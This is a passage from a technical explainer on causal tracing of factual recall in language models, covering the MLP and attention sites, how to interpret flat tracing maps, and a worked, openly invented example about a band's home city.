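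The pattern changed much more when Niu and colleagues traced grammar. For subject-verb agreement, MLPs had their strongest effects around layers 30 to 35, later than attention, which peaked around layer 25. A prompt whose next word depends mainly on grammar may therefore give a clear map, but with peaks in different places from those expected for recall.

A map limited to MLPs can also look faint because attention layers do part of the recall. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, using 100 correctly predicted facts for each. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, early MLPs had large effects at the subject's last token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention layers had unusually large effects. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen-based models recall facts more through attention than through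 MLPs.

The next experiment by Choe and colleagues gave contrary evidence. They restored clean states while keeping one sublayer at its corrupted output. When that sublayer was the attention layer with the most concentrated effect, the restoration effect fell by only 8% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and not at all in the DeepSeek model. When it was the corresponding MLP layer, the effect fell by about 84% in both models. They suggest that information can bypass a blocked attention layer.

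They then switched off five layers at a time and counted how many of the model's 50 likeliest tokens were related to the subject. By this measure, early attention in the Qwen-based models did matter. But the count includes any word associated with the subject, so it is weak evidence of whether the model recalled the requested fact.

These results fit together if early attention assembles the name and MLPs then look up the fact. Restoring attention would give the MLPs a clean name, so it could have a large effect that vanished when the MLPs stayed corrupted. Park and Jo also found some early attention effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Dream, but the MLP site remained the main one, so it is too early to say that attention replaces MLPs in these models. Mapping only MLPs in a Qwen model may still underestimate the early site.

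### How many confident facts could have flat maps?

None of these studies reports how many confidently answered facts have flat individual maps, but Park and Jo's averages give a rough upper limit for the left-to-right models. The average normalised effect at the early site was 86% across the 283 facts in LLaMA's top band. If no fact's effect exceeded 100%, at most 14% of those facts could have had no effect there, and at most 28% could have had an effect below 50%. The limits for Qwen2.5-7B's top band are 7% and 14%, but they are based on only 36 facts.

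The limits are approximate. Individual ratios can exceed 100%, which would allow more flat maps. Some subjects may be a single token, which guarantees an effect in the lowest layers. The tables also don't show whether the peaks belong to single hidden states or to windows of ten MLP layers, and a fact spread over neighbouring layers could have a strong peak in either. Even so, most facts that these two models answer with near certainty seem to have an early site.

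By the same calculation, 51% of LLaDA's most confident facts could have no effect at the early site, as could 86% of those in the band from 0.4 to 0.5. Diffuse maps therefore remain after controlling for confidence, although the clearest evidence comes from averages over diffusion models. The facts may be stored across many components, or the noise may be more disruptive. The second explanation would be easy to check, because Park and Jo needed a corrupted probability to calculate every normalised effect and could compare these probabilities band by band without running the models again.

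## What can be concluded from a single map with no peak?

If models usually recall facts at the early site, a flat map is some evidence against recall. That evidence is weaker the more often recalled facts also give flat maps. Saynova and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they trained their small classifier to sort the maps of single prompts into recalled facts, shortcuts, guesses and generic text.

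### What a classifier can read from one map

The classifier was a neural network with one layer of 50 neurons. Its inputs were the indirect effects at every layer for the first and last tokens of the subject and the last token of the prompt. Its accuracy was 72% or 73% for GPT-2 XL (the paper gives both figures), 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B. Random labels would score 25%. The table shows the classifier's labels for 1,000 test maps from GPT-2 XL.

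| True kind | Label: exact recall | Label: shortcut | Label: guess | Label: generic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 180 | 52 | 15 | 3 |
| Shortcut | 28 | 184 | 29 | 9 |
| Guess | 15 | 51 | 138 | 46 |
| Generic text | 2 | 11 | 10 | 227 |

The classifier doesn't report whether a map is flat, but any label other than exact recall is a reasonable stand-in for a map with no recall peak. It gave such a label to 70 of the 250 recalled facts (28%) and to 235 of the 250 guesses (94%). A map like this is therefore about 3.4 times as likely to come from a guess as from a recalled fact, if both are equally common, and seeing one multiplies the odds accordingly:

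$$\frac{P(\text{guess} \mid \text{no recall label})}{P(\text{recall} \mid \text{no recall label})} = \frac{P(\text{guess})}{P(\text{recall})} \times \frac{0.94}{0.28}$$

If a guess and recall were equally likely beforehand, a flat map raises the probability of a guess to 77%. But if the model was already known to recall nine in ten of the candidate facts, the probability rises only from 10% to 27%, so most flat maps in that sample would come from recalled facts. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier gave another label to 225 of 250 guesses and only 32 of 250 recalled facts, so such a label raises the odds of a guess by a factor of about 7.

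| Share of guesses beforehand | Probability of a guess afterwards, GPT-2 XL | Probability of a guess afterwards, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 44% |
| 23% | 50% | 68% |
| 50% | 77% | 88% |
| 85% | 95% | 98% |

Calderon and colleagues found encoding-failure rates of 23% for the largest Gemma3 model and 85% for the smallest, so the rows that use those rates only illustrate how much the starting point matters.

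A peak is more informative than its absence. In GPT-2 XL, the classifier labelled 180 recalled facts and 15 guesses as exact recall, a ratio of 12 to 1. It labelled 52 of the 70 recalled facts it missed as shortcuts, along with 51 guesses, so a map that looks like a shortcut, with no decisive site anywhere, hardly changes the odds between recall and guessing. A map that looks like a guess, which usually has a strong late site, favours guessing by about 9 to 1.

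These ratios probably overstate how well the method works. PrISM leaves out the doubtful cases, such as answers that are stable for only three wordings, and real samples don't contain equal numbers of each kind. Recalled facts also tend to have higher probabilities, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise confidence. GPT-2 XL's recalled facts come in about seven wordings each, and the paper doesn't mention keeping the wordings of one fact together when splitting the maps into training and test sets. If the researchers didn't keep them together, the classifier had already seen nearly every test fact in another wording.

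The paper also gives the test set as 150 maps of each kind, but each row of its table sums to 250, which matches its total of 1,000, so the 150 is probably a mistake. Even with 250 independent maps of each kind, the factor of 3.4 could be anywhere from about 2.8 to 4.2 because of sampling error alone.

A bigger limitation is that the classifier has no category for weak noise, ambiguous wording or diffuse storage. A recalled fact stored across many components would be counted among the 70 misses. Deciding between these explanations requires information from outside the map.

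### One flat map, checked in order

Suppose a researcher traces "Philadelphia" after "The Disco Biscuits formed in", a prompt about a rock band from that city. The model has 32 layers, and the researcher restores five MLP layers at a time. No restoration raises the answer's probability by more than 0.6 percentage points. The band is real, but the model and these results are invented.

The checks below come from separate studies, and nobody has validated their order as a protocol. Those that need no further restorations come first.

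A peak may be somewhere unexpected, so it helps to look at the whole map before starting. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* plotted the tracing peaks of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Many, including some at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20, were outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually make changes. The Disco Biscuits map has no such peak.

In the clean run, "Philadelphia" has a probability of 6% and ranks third, behind "the" and the beginning of a year. The total effect can't exceed 6 percentage points, so the map would probably look blank whether or not the model knew the fact. The low rank and probability make missing knowledge and an ambiguous prompt more likely explanations. They make a give-away prompt less likely, because such a prompt would normally make the answer probable. They don't support diffuse storage, since so low a probability would hide a concentrated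 site as well.

Adding noise to the band's name lowers the probability of "Philadelphia" from 6% to 1.5%, averaged over ten draws. The total effect is only 4.5 points, but that is 75% of the original probability, so weak noise is an unlikely explanation. A give-away prompt becomes even less likely, because the answer evidently depends on the name. If the noise had lowered the probability only to 5.5%, both explanations would have become more likely, and the researcher would need to repeat the trace with stronger noise.

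Noise that removes the answer can still distort the trace. Zhang and Nanda restored a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small that help the model choose between two names. This recovered all of the lost logit difference when they had corrupted the prompt by swapping names, but only 49% when they had used noise. The later heads that read the restored heads' output returned nearly to normal only after the name swap. Restoring the right state can therefore fail to recover the answer because noise has disrupted the components that use that state. Replacing the Disco Biscuits with another band, instead of adding noise, would test for this, although noise has generally given higher peaks in factual prompts.

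Replacing the band's name with "The organisation", as in the prompt filter of Saynova and colleagues, lowers the probability of "Philadelphia" to 0.05%. The name makes the answer 120 times as likely, so the rest of the prompt almost certainly doesn't give it away. The name itself could still contain a cue.

"Philadelphia" is among the model's top three predictions for seven of eight wordings of the prompt. The model gives it a probability of 64% after "The Disco Biscuits are a band from the city of". It now looks unlikely that the answer is an unstable guess. An ambiguous prompt is a more likely explanation than before, because the probability rose when the wording specified the type of answer.

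Maps from several wordings are better evidence than a single map. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) traced four types of prompt that ask about the date directly, as questions and as sentences to continue. No layer or token position was important across all four types, unlike in the paper's associative task, and the paper attributes this to the lack of a stable causal pathway. But a model that is unsure of the year could produce the same inconsistency, so the result doesn't by itself favour diffuse storage.

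To check the set of valid answers, the researcher adds up the probabilities of complete city names after the original prompt. The model gives 7% to "Philadelphia" or "Philly" and 2% to all other cities, so when it names a city it is right 78% of the time. Most of the remaining 91% is on "the" and on years. This result again makes an ambiguous prompt more likely as the explanation and missing knowledge less likely. A correct year would show that the model knows when the band formed, but it wouldn't be evidence that it knows where.

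**Repeated sampling and a recognition question.** When asked which city the band formed in, the model answers correctly in 29 of 32 samples. The researcher also gives it four options, following Calderon and colleagues, who matched the wrong options to the right one by type and theme and put the right one in each position equally often. The model picks the correct answer, Philadelphia, in all eight trials, which random guessing would do about once in 65,000 attempts. It is now very unlikely that the model doesn't know the fact, although a model with a strong enough association between the band and the city would also pass both tests.

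The recognition question matters more when sampling fails. If the model's samples are wrong but it then chooses the correct answer, that would suggest it has stored the fact but can't produce it, especially if the subject is obscure and the model is large. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts for the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% for the least viewed, while direct recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%.

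**A second metric and wider windows.** The researcher now repeats the restoration at the name's last token, varying the number of MLP layers restored.

| Restored at the name's last token | Probability of "Philadelphia" | Share of lost probability recovered | Share of lost log-odds recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Best single layer | 1.65% | 3% | 7% |
| Best five layers | 2.1% | 13% | 24% |
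| Best ten layers | 3.0% | 33% | 49% |

The five-layer restoration that looks negligible in percentage points recovers about a quarter of the lost log-odds. To rule out a general boost to city names, the researcher compares "Philadelphia" with "Boston", the kind of contrast used in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. Restoring ten layers recovers 46% of the lost logit difference, which means the state carries information that favours Philadelphia in particular. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics for this reason.

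Some increase with wider windows is normal, so it isn't enough to show that storage is diffuse. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring several MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL with restoring them separately and adding up the gains. When they corrupted the prompt with noise and measured probability, the peak for joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak for the summed gains, for windows of three, five and ten layers. They suggest that restoring a window may block corrupted information from passing between its layers, or that the layers may do something together that none can do alone. If the separate gains from the ten layers here add up to 0.95 points, the joint gain of 1.5 points is about 1.6 times as large, which is in line with their result for ten layers.

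Facts that the model certainly knows are a better comparison. Suppose the researcher traces 20 well-known bands in the same way, and restoring ten layers recovers between 40% and 60% of the lost log-odds for most of them. The 49% recovered for the Disco Biscuits would then be ordinary. The most likely explanation would be that an ambiguous wording made an ordinary site hard to see, rather than that the fact is stored diffusely.

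Tracing the more specific Disco Biscuits prompt, which gave "Philadelphia" a probability of 64%, would directly test whether ambiguity explains the original flat map. If the new map has an early peak, ambiguity is enough to explain the flat one. If it stays flat even with this much probability to recover, that is some evidence for diffuse storage. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* has an example of a good test prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of", after which GPT-J gave the right answer a probability of 92.3%, and noise cut it to 0.1%.

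In that case, the researcher could also reverse the experiment and copy noisy states into the clean run. This can expose components that work only in combination, although backup components may hide some of the damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, but the remaining effect is still large enough to see in many cases.

### What each explanation predicts

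The predictions below are for a trace of the correct answer and describe typical cases.

| Check | Missing knowledge | Ambiguity | Give-away prompt | Too little noise | Diffuse storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and clean probability | Usually low | Low, with other valid continuations ahead | High | Can be high | Can be high |
| Share removed by noise | Varies | Large | Small or negative | Small | Large |
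| Prompt without its subject | Answer stays unlikely | Answer becomes less likely | Answer stays likely | Answer becomes less likely | Answer becomes less likely |
| Paraphrases | Answer changes | Specific wording raises the probability | Answer may change when the cue goes | Answer is stable | Answer is stable |
| Set of valid answers | No better than matched wrong answers | Much more probable than the one answer | Little change | Little change | Little change |
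| Sampling and recognition | Mostly wrong, near chance | Right when the question is specific | Either | Right | Right |
| Second metric | No clear early site | An early site may appear | Still little effect | Still little effect | Effects remain spread out |
| Wider windows | Little gain | Same gain as for other known facts | Little gain | Little gain until noise is stronger | Unusually large gain from joint restoration |

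Weak noise and a prompt that gives away the answer both produce a small total effect, and removing the subject usually shows which one is the cause. But when the wording gives away a fact, the checks can't show whether the model also knows it, so testing that requires a prompt without the cue.

Ambiguity and missing knowledge can occur together. If a more specific prompt removes the ambiguity but the model still gives the correct answer a low probability, it may lack the fact or may have failed to recall it. Failed recall is more likely if the model picks the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A wrong choice doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, because it may handle multiple-choice questions badly.

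The hardest explanations to tell apart are diffuse storage of the fact and a stable association with the subject. A model that links the Disco Biscuits with Philadelphia, without having stored where they formed, could answer correctly in every wording, sample and multiple-choice question. Adding noise to the band's name would remove that answer, and the association might involve many components. All eight checks could then give the results expected for a diffusely stored fact. Questions about other relations, such as where the band recorded its albums, might expose the association if the model answers "Philadelphia" when the true answer is different.

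It is also hard to tell from a flat map whether the weights store a fact in many places or in one place, with the information spreading across several tokens after the model retrieves it. Restoring the whole name at one layer helps only if none of the information has already moved to later words. The ambiguity therefore remains even when the model passes every test of whether it knows the fact.
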